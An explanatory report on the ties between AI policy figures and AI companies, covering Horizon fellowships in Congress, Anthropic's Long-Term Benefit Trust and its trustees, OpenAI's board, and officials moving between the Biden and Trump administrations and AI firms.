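Horizon was a year old and little known when Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* appeared. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead on AI legislation. Politico found that each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing the developers of advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees and at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Photographs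 from a closed Senate forum on AI that September showed at least two fellows in the room.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws that could benefit the funder's backers. David Skaggs, a former congressman and former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. Two academic critics, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, worried that the network was drawing attention away from present harms such as bias and toward speculative disasters, and that licensing would protect the leading companies from competition.

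Politico also found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, which said the fellowship programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's "interests in global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. By the time Politico published, the wording about shared interests was missing from Horizon's page on the fellowship.

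Zwetsloot replied that Horizon did not pursue policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. He did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even in the first year. He called the idea that its funders or grantees were after money "misguided", and argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic most.

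The 2022 document is better evidence than either side's later statements because it predates the controversy. It does not contradict Zwetsloot outright, since a programme can seek people interested in catastrophic risk without testing their beliefs about it. But such an invitation affects who applies, and a class drawn from people with that interest will probably worry about catastrophic risk more than the average congressional aide does.

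Stretton's charge is strongest on policy interests. Open Philanthropy openly wanted Congress to act on catastrophic risk and was paying people who helped write AI bills. The financial interest is more remote. Horizon pays a fellow who works for a senator, Open Philanthropy supported Horizon, and Open Philanthropy's main donor owned shares in Anthropic. Stretton's claim that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" goes too far. One fellow had just left OpenAI, but Politico did not find that any AI company was paying fellows' salaries.

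Companies also reach Congress through lobbyists. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) compares the fellowship with the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on federal lobbying in 2022. That is more than twenty times what Open Philanthropy had set aside for the first class. However, lobbyists must register and name their clients, and they do not work in the senator's office as members of the team. This difference supports Skaggs's call for disclosure even if nobody has done anything improper.

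The senators' offices said that fellows worked under supervision and that members made their own decisions. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. An aide to the Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, and had since joined the staff full-time.

Politico gave the IPA as the legal basis for fellows in both Congress and agencies. That is doubtful for Congress, because the act mainly covers lending staff to executive agencies, and the House and Senate have their own ethics rules for fellows.

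### Other routes into policy work

Zwetsloot and Levine both defended Horizon by pointing to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which also pay for fellows in Congress. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* announces the programme's sixteenth class, 15 technologists who will work in House and Senate offices in 2026 and advise on subjects including export controls. The AAAS, the largest general society of American scientists, also sends scientists to agencies. Joseph Keller was an AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation before Open Philanthropy paid for his place at the Brookings Institution in 2022.

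These programmes are less separate from Horizon than the defence implies. Cause IQ records grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress, $150,000 to the AAAS and about $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists. The AAAS grant is trivial for an organisation of its size, but the TechCongress grant may not be.

A similar dispute had already arisen in 2022, when Politico reported that Eric Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid some staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Venkatasubramanian, who helped write that office's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, later said that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook". Schmidt's funding raises a stronger concern about financial interests than Open Philanthropy's, because he was a technology investor.

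Research fellowships prepare people for policy jobs without putting them in government. Open Philanthropy partly funds RAND's training programme in technology policy, and RAND also hosts Horizon fellows. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, lists 28 people in its *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, including a US Marine Corps pilot, a German politician and an official of the British government's AI Security Institute. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) ran a research fellowship in Washington from June to August 2026, according to its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up*.

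People often do more than one of these fellowships. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat in the 2026 IAPS group, had just finished a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. One member of Open Philanthropy's 2022 class had also completed one there earlier. Adding up the programmes' sizes would therefore count some people twice.

Horizon has added shorter programs. Its Career Accelerator gives money and contacts to people who need a few months to move into AI policy, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). In August 2026 it also scheduled a free three-day workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that has its own Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. Harvard's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* lists export controls and "China's AI ecosystem" among the topics. Of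 the 42 people who attended the year before, some now work at or with the White House science office, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Heritage and CSIS. A three-day workshop creates a much weaker tie than two years of salary, but the partnership brings Horizon close to the Republicans who now run the executive branch.

### What fellows think and do about China

The Washington Examiner found two fellows whose published profiles mention export controls. One worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, where, according to Horizon, her work included "supporting export controls". The other, a data scientist, worked at BIS and studied whether controls could reduce dangers involving both AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government.

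Two people out of more than 80 may be an undercount, because the profiles describe work that Horizon chose to publicise. A fellow who spent a year on chip policy may have a profile that mentions only "emerging technology". Other fellows have clearly worked on unrelated things, including one who helped to run the government's programme of free home Covid tests.

There seems to be no survey of Horizon fellows' views on export controls or on racing China. An anonymous person close to Horizon, who had socialised with fellows, told the Examiner that their opinions on export controls varied widely and that some fellows were sceptical of the controls. Some fellows have also published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. This evidence is anecdotal, and the anonymous source may be friendly to Horizon, but it suggests that fellows do not all hold the same views.

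The IAPS biographies give a little more detail about interests, though not opinions. Severin Field works on the geopolitics of compute, including export controls. Duff has studied how Chinese internet users discuss Western essays on advanced AI. Ethan Chiu, who studies chip supply chains, has worked for the House select committee on China. Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a philosopher, studies when racing towards advanced AI stops serving the country or company that races, so at least one of these programmes supports research that questions racing.

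A fellow's influence is hardest to judge in the case of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. While his office had a Horizon fellow, it worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Even if the fellow did help, it would be unclear whether the placement led to the bill, because hosts choose their fellows, and a senator who already wanted tight controls had good reason to pick someone who could help write them.

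## Which policy figures hold governing or advisory seats at AI companies?

People who sit on a company's board or trust usually have another job as well. The heads of RAND, CNAS and the Carnegie Endowment have served as trustees of Anthropic while running their institutes. OpenAI's directors have included a CSET researcher and a former head of the National Security Agency. Technology executives have also sat on committees that advise the government on AI.

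### What Anthropic's trustees can do

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who appoint the chief executive and oversee the business. Anthropic gives much of the power to elect directors to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust owns one special share, which earns nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, says this power was phased in, and that the trustees could at first choose only one director of five.

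According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, the seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this control lapses once the founders' joint holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's share of control has no expiry date, so trustees may matter more later.

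Anthropic states in its filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They choose directors and give advice. The company must also warn them before it takes certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous writer loops. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. The lawyers mention only advance notice, so a trustee who objected would probably have to work through the directors.

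The trust's majority on the board is also not fully secure. One of the four directors it chose, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Under the rules from before the share sale, as loops describes them, the chief executive broke ties. ifeng Tech's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article, adds that the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for one "designated" seat and send the decision to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article. The blogger Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

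A trustee's influence over what Anthropic tells the government about chips is remote. The trustees help choose the directors, who supervise the executives, who decide what the company will argue. Trustees can also advise the executives directly, but outsiders cannot see that advice.

### How Anthropic chooses its trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but they must first consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments. Morley and colleagues present this as a balance between independence and a close working relationship. But Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could either help to preserve the company's mission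 or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

Nine people have served on the trust. In October 2026, it had four members and one vacant seat, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

| Trustee | Main post when appointed | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 to present |
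| Jason Matheny | President of RAND | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health nonprofit | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of CNAS | June 2025 to present |
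| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | June or July 2026 to present |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist and government adviser | October 2026 to present |

Going by these dates, the trust has not had five members since Matheny left. For several months in 2026 it had only three, and two of them, Fontaine and Cuéllar, ran think tanks that work on China policy. During those months the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. Think tank heads were then a majority of the people who could choose most of that board, which is a much stronger tie than one seat among five.

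Most of the first trustees came from global health, effective altruism or AI safety, but national security backgrounds have since become more prominent. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

### Fontaine and Cuéllar after Matheny

Matheny gave up the trusteeship within months, which resolved his possible conflict with RAND's policy work. Fontaine has kept both posts, and was still running CNAS in October 2026, sixteen months after he joined the trust. He previously worked at the National Security Council, at the State Department and in Congress, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the secretary of defense.

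In a remark published with Anthropic's announcement of Fontaine's appointment, chief executive Dario Amodei welcomed the appointment and restated his belief that democracies must keep the lead in responsible AI development. That belief is close to the premise of racing, but it does not commit Fontaine or CNAS's scholars to any policy on chips. Fontaine spoke of AI's effects on security, jobs and human relationships.

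Cuéllar joined in January 2026 while he was president of Carnegie. He also chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, one of CSET's donors, according to Anthropic (2026). He had served three presidential administrations and helped lead a California working group on advanced AI models. He had already announced that he would leave Carnegie in July to return to Stanford University.

Cuéllar left his new Stanford posts in August, after about a month, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments worldwide. The board chair of the research centre he had just taken over said the move "comes as a surprise to all of us", according to Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026).

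Within seven months, Cuéllar went from overseeing Anthropic on the public's behalf to representing it to governments. Anthropic announced that he had stepped down from the trust to take the job, but did not say when talks about it began. If they began while he was a trustee, he had a conflict of interest, because he was discussing employment with executives whom the trust's directors supervised.

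### Why owning no shares does not remove a divided loyalty

Anthropic uses "financially disinterested" to mean that trustees have no financial stake in the company. Neither its 2023 description of the trust nor its lawyers' account states the trustees' pay. A fixed fee would not depend on the share price, but it would still give a trustee a reason to want another term. A person with no shares can also later take a job at the company, as Cuéllar did.

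Loyalties can conflict even when no money is involved. Suppose a CNAS scholar concludes that the United States should sell China more advanced chips. Anthropic has campaigned for the opposite policy, and its Chinese competitors would gain compute. Fontaine would lose no money if CNAS published the paper, but he would head an institute whose advice could hurt a company he helps to oversee. Readers may also distrust a paper in favour of tight controls, even if its author has never discussed the subject with Fontaine.

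Confidential information makes this harder. Trustees have a broad right to ask Anthropic for information that serves the trust's purpose, although the company can withhold some, such as customers' secrets. A trustee might learn that an unreleased model is much more capable than outsiders assume. If colleagues at the think tank were about to publish a mistaken estimate, the trustee could let the error stand or steer them away from it without explaining why, and either would be bad for the research.

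Institutes usually deal with such problems through recusal, where the person steps aside from a decision. Anthropic did not mention recusal at CNAS or Carnegie when it announced the appointments of Fontaine and Cuéllar, and the institutes would have to write any such rules themselves. They could easily keep a president from editing papers on export controls, but it would be much harder to keep a president away from budgets, fundraising and promotions, which also affect what scholars study. Even with recusal, staff would know about the seat and might avoid a subject without being asked.

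There is a good case for putting people like Fontaine on the trust. Anthropic's models raise questions about war, espionage and relations with China that engineers and investors are rarely trained to answer. A trustee without shares is also freer to support caution when it would cost the company money. Trustees can also influence the company, not just be influenced by it, since someone who knows how governments behave may talk a company out of a naive policy.

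But this is mainly an argument for expertise, and a company can find that in people who do not run policy institutes. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence, but he does not decide what a think tank publishes. A company could also appoint retired officials. A sitting think tank president brings current knowledge and contacts, but those contacts are also the reason for concern. If a company appoints one anyway, the institute can at least disclose the seat in every publication that bears on the company's interests.

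### Directors from Open Philanthropy

Two senior staff at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, have sat on the boards of AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, joined OpenAI's board in 2017 as part of an arrangement in which the foundation gave OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, $30 million. He left in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's grants on AI policy, was on Anthropic's board in 2023 and had left by mid-2024.

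Muehlhauser was a director of Anthropic when he recommended that a foundation make the October 2023 gift to RAND. Matheny, who ran RAND, was also helping to oversee Anthropic as a trustee. Muehlhauser's good opinion of Matheny probably dates from the first CSET grant, before either man had a role at the company. RAND's readers would still have wanted to know about the overlap.

### OpenAI's board

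Helen Toner was a director of OpenAI from 2021 to 2023 while working at CSET. In October 2023 she and two colleagues published a CSET paper comparing OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to delay its own chatbot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected that a director should not have published such criticism. This dispute differs from what critics of such seats usually fear, which is that a company will gain a friendly think tank.

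On November 17 Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and Toner left the board. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The directors had the legal power to remove Altman but could not keep him out. Anthropic's trustees might face the same difficulty if they ever used their powers against the founders.

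Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee that June. He also became the founding director of a national security institute at Vanderbilt University. Like Fontaine, he leads an institute that studies security while helping to govern an AI company.

The two companies give these people different powers. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation and owns 26% of it. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors, and the safety committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have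 no comparable power over a release.

OpenAI's overseers are less separate from the business. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, which reduces this problem for him. In September 2026 the foundation also appointed Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees. He attends meetings of OpenAI's company board but has no vote.

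Chris Liddell, who sits on Anthropic's board, was an official in Trump's first White House and earlier the chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. He and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL. The trust probably chose him, as loops infers from how the other directors got their seats. Anthropic's governing seats thus connect it to Republicans as well as to the think tanks and foundations its critics usually mention.

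### Advisory councils and government committees

In August 2025 Anthropic created an advisory council for national security and the public sector, whose members included the former senators Roy Blunt, a Republican, and Jon Tester, a Democrat. Its members cannot remove a director or stop a release. A council like this is a weak check on a company, but it gives the company access to experienced people and may help it understand and reach officials.

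Technology executives have held many seats on government advisory bodies. Eric Schmidt chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, from 2016 to 2020, and for much of that time he was also a director of Google's parent company. He also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. All four companies sold cloud computing, so they stood to gain if the government used more AI.

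Schmidt also chaired the board of New America, a Washington think tank that Google helped to fund, until 2016. In 2017 New America parted with a group of researchers who had praised a European antitrust fine against Google. Their leader, Barry Lynn, blamed pressure from Google, but New America denied it. The dispute did not concern China, and Schmidt no longer chaired the board, but it shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell an ordinary personnel decision from a favour to a donor.

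Later committees brought together companies that disagree about chip sales. The National AI Advisory Committee, which the Commerce Department appointed in 2022, included Keith Strier of Nvidia, James Manyika of Google and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed Altman, Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the heads of Microsoft, AMD and Google's parent to a board that advised it on AI and critical infrastructure. The Trump administration dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees in January 2025.

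Five months later the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it. They included Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta and Kevin Weil of OpenAI. These men kept their company jobs, and their commissions tie them to the government more formally than a committee seat would.

With some exceptions, the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires many government committees to have a fair balance of views among their members and to open their meetings to the public. The act doesn't cover companies' own councils and trusts, so Anthropic's trustees can meet in private and need not represent a range of opinion on China.

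## Who has moved between AI companies and the executive branch?

About a hundred senior officials from the Biden administration have joined the AI industry. Trump has appointed technology investors and executives to several posts that deal with AI, and some of his officials have since left for AI companies too. Supporters of each administration accuse the other of letting companies shape policy through this "revolving door" between government posts and the companies those posts affect.

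### Biden officials who joined the industry

The fullest count of moves out of government is *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), which listed 98 people when it appeared on August 3. It was published by the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog that scrutinises executive branch appointments. The group's researchers searched for people who had worked in the executive branch under Biden and now worked for an AI company or sat on its board. They judged seniority by job title and scope of work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records.

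The group defines the AI industry broadly. A company must depend heavily on AI to be included, but the list covers chip makers, cloud companies, defence contractors, lobby groups, consultants and venture capital firms as well as the companies that train models. Someone who advises a trade association therefore counts the same as someone who runs policy at OpenAI.

Nine days later, the Revolving Door Project's newsletter *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the total at more than 100 and gave figures for four companies.

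| Company | Former Biden officials | Where they had worked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 | Commerce, Defense, Justice, Treasury, White House |
| Anthropic | 14 | Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security, State, White House |
| Meta | 9 | State, White House |
| Palantir | 3 | Defense and Homeland Security (the two officials named) |

These four companies account for 48 people, so more than half of the people on the list went elsewhere. The newsletter does not break the list down by agency. It names Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as parts of the industry but gives no figures for them, so it is unclear whether they hired fewer.

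A count like this can't show whether AI companies hire an unusual number of former officials without figures for how many went to banks, law firms or universities, and how many senior officials left government in total. The tracker also deliberately omits everyone who has left the Trump administration. It is meant to discourage a future Democratic president from giving the people on it jobs in AI policy or procurement.

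Of the 13 officials the newsletter names, only three clearly worked on China or chips. Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz, both now at OpenAI, came from the Commerce Department office that subsidises chip factories in the United States. Dwyer oversaw the building of its $39 billion investment portfolio, and Schwartz led its national security division. The third is Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic. Two of his colleagues, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee, also came from the National Security Council and may have worked on China, but the newsletter does not describe their duties. Most of the others worked in fields such as European diplomacy, special operations and homeland security.

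The newsletter does not place any of the 13 at BIS, the office that writes export controls. The 13 are not a random sample, since the group picked them to make a point about lobbying and government contracts. Even so, the total of 100 is a poor measure of ties on China policy, which depend on a few people.

### From CSET to the White House to Anthropic

Chhabra's career connects more of the organisations in this debate than almost anyone else's. He has been a speechwriter to a secretary of defense, director of a Brookings Institution project on international order, and a senior fellow at CSET. From 2021 to 2025 he coordinated policy on technology and national security at the National Security Council. According to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*, he led the development of US policy on export controls and on investment into and out of the country, and led diplomacy on these matters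 with Japan, South Korea, India, the European Union and others.

Tarun Chhabra joined Anthropic in 2025 and is its head of national security policy. He is also a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's biography, *Tarun Chhabra*. The commission, which advises Congress, published the biography for his first testimony to it.

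Chhabra went from CSET, a think tank that Open Philanthropy paid to create, to the White House, and then to Anthropic, in which the foundation's main donor had invested. Both moves also have ordinary explanations. The White House wanted people who understood Chinese technology, and CSET employed them. Anthropic supports tight controls and wanted someone who knew how they worked.

He is unlikely to have written the first controls with a job at Anthropic in mind, because they came out in October 2022, when Anthropic was a small company that had not yet released Claude. The diffusion rule of January 2025 came closer to his move, but it would have required licences for closed model weights, including Anthropic's.

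Anthropic gained an employee who knows how officials weigh a chip rule, which objections they take seriously and whom to call in Tokyo or Brussels. Smaller companies and most critics of the controls have nobody with that experience.

Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny had brought into the White House from Georgetown, became Biden's special adviser on AI. The news site Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of the chip restrictions, according to the Washington Examiner. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* reported that he was an adviser to Anthropic by mid-2025. That is a looser tie than employment, and the article does not say whether Anthropic paid him.

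Two other hires in the same article had less to do with China. Elizabeth Kelly worked on economic policy at the White House and then became the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute, before joining Anthropic in March 2025 as head of beneficial deployments. Benjamin Merkel, Biden's former liaison with the Senate, became a legislative analyst. The Daily Beast's description of all the hires as a Democratic opposition in exile is more a joke than a finding, but Chhabra and Buchanan did have central roles in chip policy and both went to the same company.

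### Companies that hire from both parties

OpenAI has hired more former Biden officials than any other company on the tracker. Katrina Mulligan, who held a senior Pentagon post on special operations, runs its national security partnerships with the government. Sasha Baker, who served at the Pentagon and the National Security Council, works on its national security policy.

In 2026 OpenAI also began hiring prominent people from the Trump administration. As a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Dean Ball was a main author of the AI Action Plan, the administration's central statement of AI policy. He then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that later co-organised Horizon's workshop. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that he would lead a new team called Strategic Futures. The team will study the risks of advanced AI, its effects on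 jobs, and relations between AI companies and governments, according to *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026). Ball reports to the company's chief strategy officer.

Dan Driscoll moved faster, joining OpenAI in November 2026, about two months after he resigned as secretary of the Army. OpenAI named him senior counselor for national security modernization and said he would work with US allies and help its staff understand what national security institutions need. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, said the appointment could raise concerns about a conflict of interest (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*).

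AI companies hire some people from government for reasons unrelated to lobbying. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI hired from the CIA because foreign spies target AI companies. Someone who knows how intelligence services steal secrets is useful to a company whatever its views on chip exports.

Meta and Microsoft have also hired former officials from the Biden and first Trump administrations. Alicia Romano, who advised a deputy national security adviser under Biden on cyber and emerging technology, works on public policy at Meta. In January 2026 Meta made Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, its president and vice chair. Microsoft hired Lisa Monaco, Biden's deputy attorney general, as president of global affairs in 2025, and Trump publicly demanded that the company fire her.

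Anthropic has also sought Republican contacts, but so far more through lobbyists and donations than through hires of this rank. It pays Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with close ties to Trump, and in May 2026 it gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association, the Revolving Door Project found. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on its own federal lobbying and $1.54 million on outside firms, compared with OpenAI's $2.22 million and $660,000.

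Buying access has not protected Anthropic from the administration. Lutnick imposed export controls on the company's models in June 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was dealing with a Pentagon blacklist and disputes over export controls two months later, when Cuéllar left its trust to run its relations with governments.

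### From foundations to companies

Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy and a former OpenAI director, moved from a funder to an AI company without serving in government. In 2024 he was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, where he wrote about safety commitments for AI developers. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on its safety planning. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

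The marriage is a closer tie than any grant or board seat, and it predates Anthropic. It also gave him personal reasons to follow the company, so his move is a poor example of a foundation sending its people into industry. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in late 2025. Neither man's job there concerns export controls. Their moves show that the foundation and the company draw on the same small group of people who worry about advanced AI. Anyone who left the foundation for Anthropic may still have friends who decide on the foundation's grants.

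### Investors and executives in the Trump administration

Trump filled many of his technology posts with people from Silicon Valley. The table lists those whose jobs are most relevant to AI, along with each person's main previous employer.

| Official | Earlier post | Government post | Time in post |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Co-founder of Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm | White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency | January 2025 to March 2026 |
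| Sriram Krishnan | General partner at Andreessen Horowitz | Senior White House policy adviser on AI | From early 2025; due to leave by the end of June 2026 |
| Michael Kratsios | Managing director at Scale AI | Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy | From March 2025 |
| Emil Michael | Chief business officer at Uber | Under secretary of defense for research and engineering | From May 2025 |
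| Jacob Helberg | Adviser to the chief executive of Palantir | Under secretary of state for economic affairs | From October 2025 |

At least three officials have come from Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley. Besides Krishnan, Asia Times names Scott Kupor, a former managing partner who runs the Office of Personnel Management, and Peter Bowman-Davis, a former engineering fellow who was for a time the health department's acting chief AI officer. Only Krishnan's job had much to do with China. Kupor's agency sets rules for the civil service, and Bowman-Davis worked on the use of AI in health.

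Like the Biden officials, Kratsios and Helberg moved in both directions between government and companies, and both had worked on these subjects before or during their time in industry. Kratsios was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, then went to Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. Helberg advised Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the military and intelligence agencies, while serving on the commission that published Chhabra's biography.

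Most of the people in charge of chip licences came from outside the AI industry. Jeffrey Kessler, whom Trump chose to run BIS in 2025, had been a trade lawyer at WilmerHale. Lutnick and Bessent both came from finance. The technology investors, Sacks and Krishnan, worked in the White House, where they were among the main writers of the administration's AI policy.

Sacks and Krishnan's role in AI policy shrank during 2026. Sacks resigned in March and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which writes reports and recommendations for the president. South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026), a Reuters story, reported Krishnan's planned departure in June. Axios found that influence was passing to a wider group, including Lutnick, Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. Ryan Baasch of the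 National Economic Council, who had worked with Sacks and Krishnan, was reportedly continuing their work inside the White House.

That arrangement did not last either. Wiles had directed AI policy across the government for about eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, and she was no longer chief of staff when the article appeared. Because turnover is so high, a list of officials and their former employers soon goes out of date, and a tie that mattered in 2025 may have mattered much less a year later.

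### Sacks's investments and the ethics waivers

Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in a government matter that would affect their own finances. To comply, they can sell the investment that creates the conflict, stay out of the matter or obtain a waiver. Sacks did all three to some degree, and his case has drawn more criticism than any other.

Weiss (2025) reported from a memo by the Office of Government Ethics that Sacks and Craft Ventures sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency and related holdings, of which at least $85 million belonged to Sacks. The holdings included Bitcoin and shares in the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. On March 5, 2025, the White House counsel, David Warrington, gave Sacks a waiver for the remaining holdings. According to The Lever, the waiver let him work on general rules for the digital asset industry despite any conflict of interest.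 He received a second waiver, for AI, later that year.

A general rule in this sense affects a whole industry, while a contract or an investigation involves particular companies. Many important decisions about AI, including most export controls, are general, so an official with a waiver for general matters can help write them even when the official's own investments will gain.

Sacks sold his interests in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI. But he and Craft Ventures kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public (2025). Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told the station that "these are sham ethics waivers" and that they lacked rigorous, objective analysis. Sacks's spokeswoman has said that he followed the rules and that his government service cost him money.

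The figure of 400 includes many companies that a change in chip exports would not noticeably affect, because by 2025 almost any software company had some tie to AI. Investments that depend on chip sales or military contracts matter more. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) lists two of these, Craft's investment in the defence contractor Anduril and his holding in the manufacturer of Nvidia's chips, but does not give the holding's size or dates.

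It is also unclear how closely anyone outside the White House examined the waivers. The law requires consultation with the Office of Government Ethics but not its agreement. Trump fired the office's director a month before the first waiver. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that nobody could tell whether the office had supported or opposed the waiver, or whether the White House had consulted it before or after the firing.

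Sacks was a special government employee, a category Congress created so that agencies could get part-time help from outside experts. These employees may work for the government on at most 130 days in any 365, an average of two and a half days a week. Unlike ordinary officials, they may still take a private salary for that time. Sacks remained a general partner at Craft.

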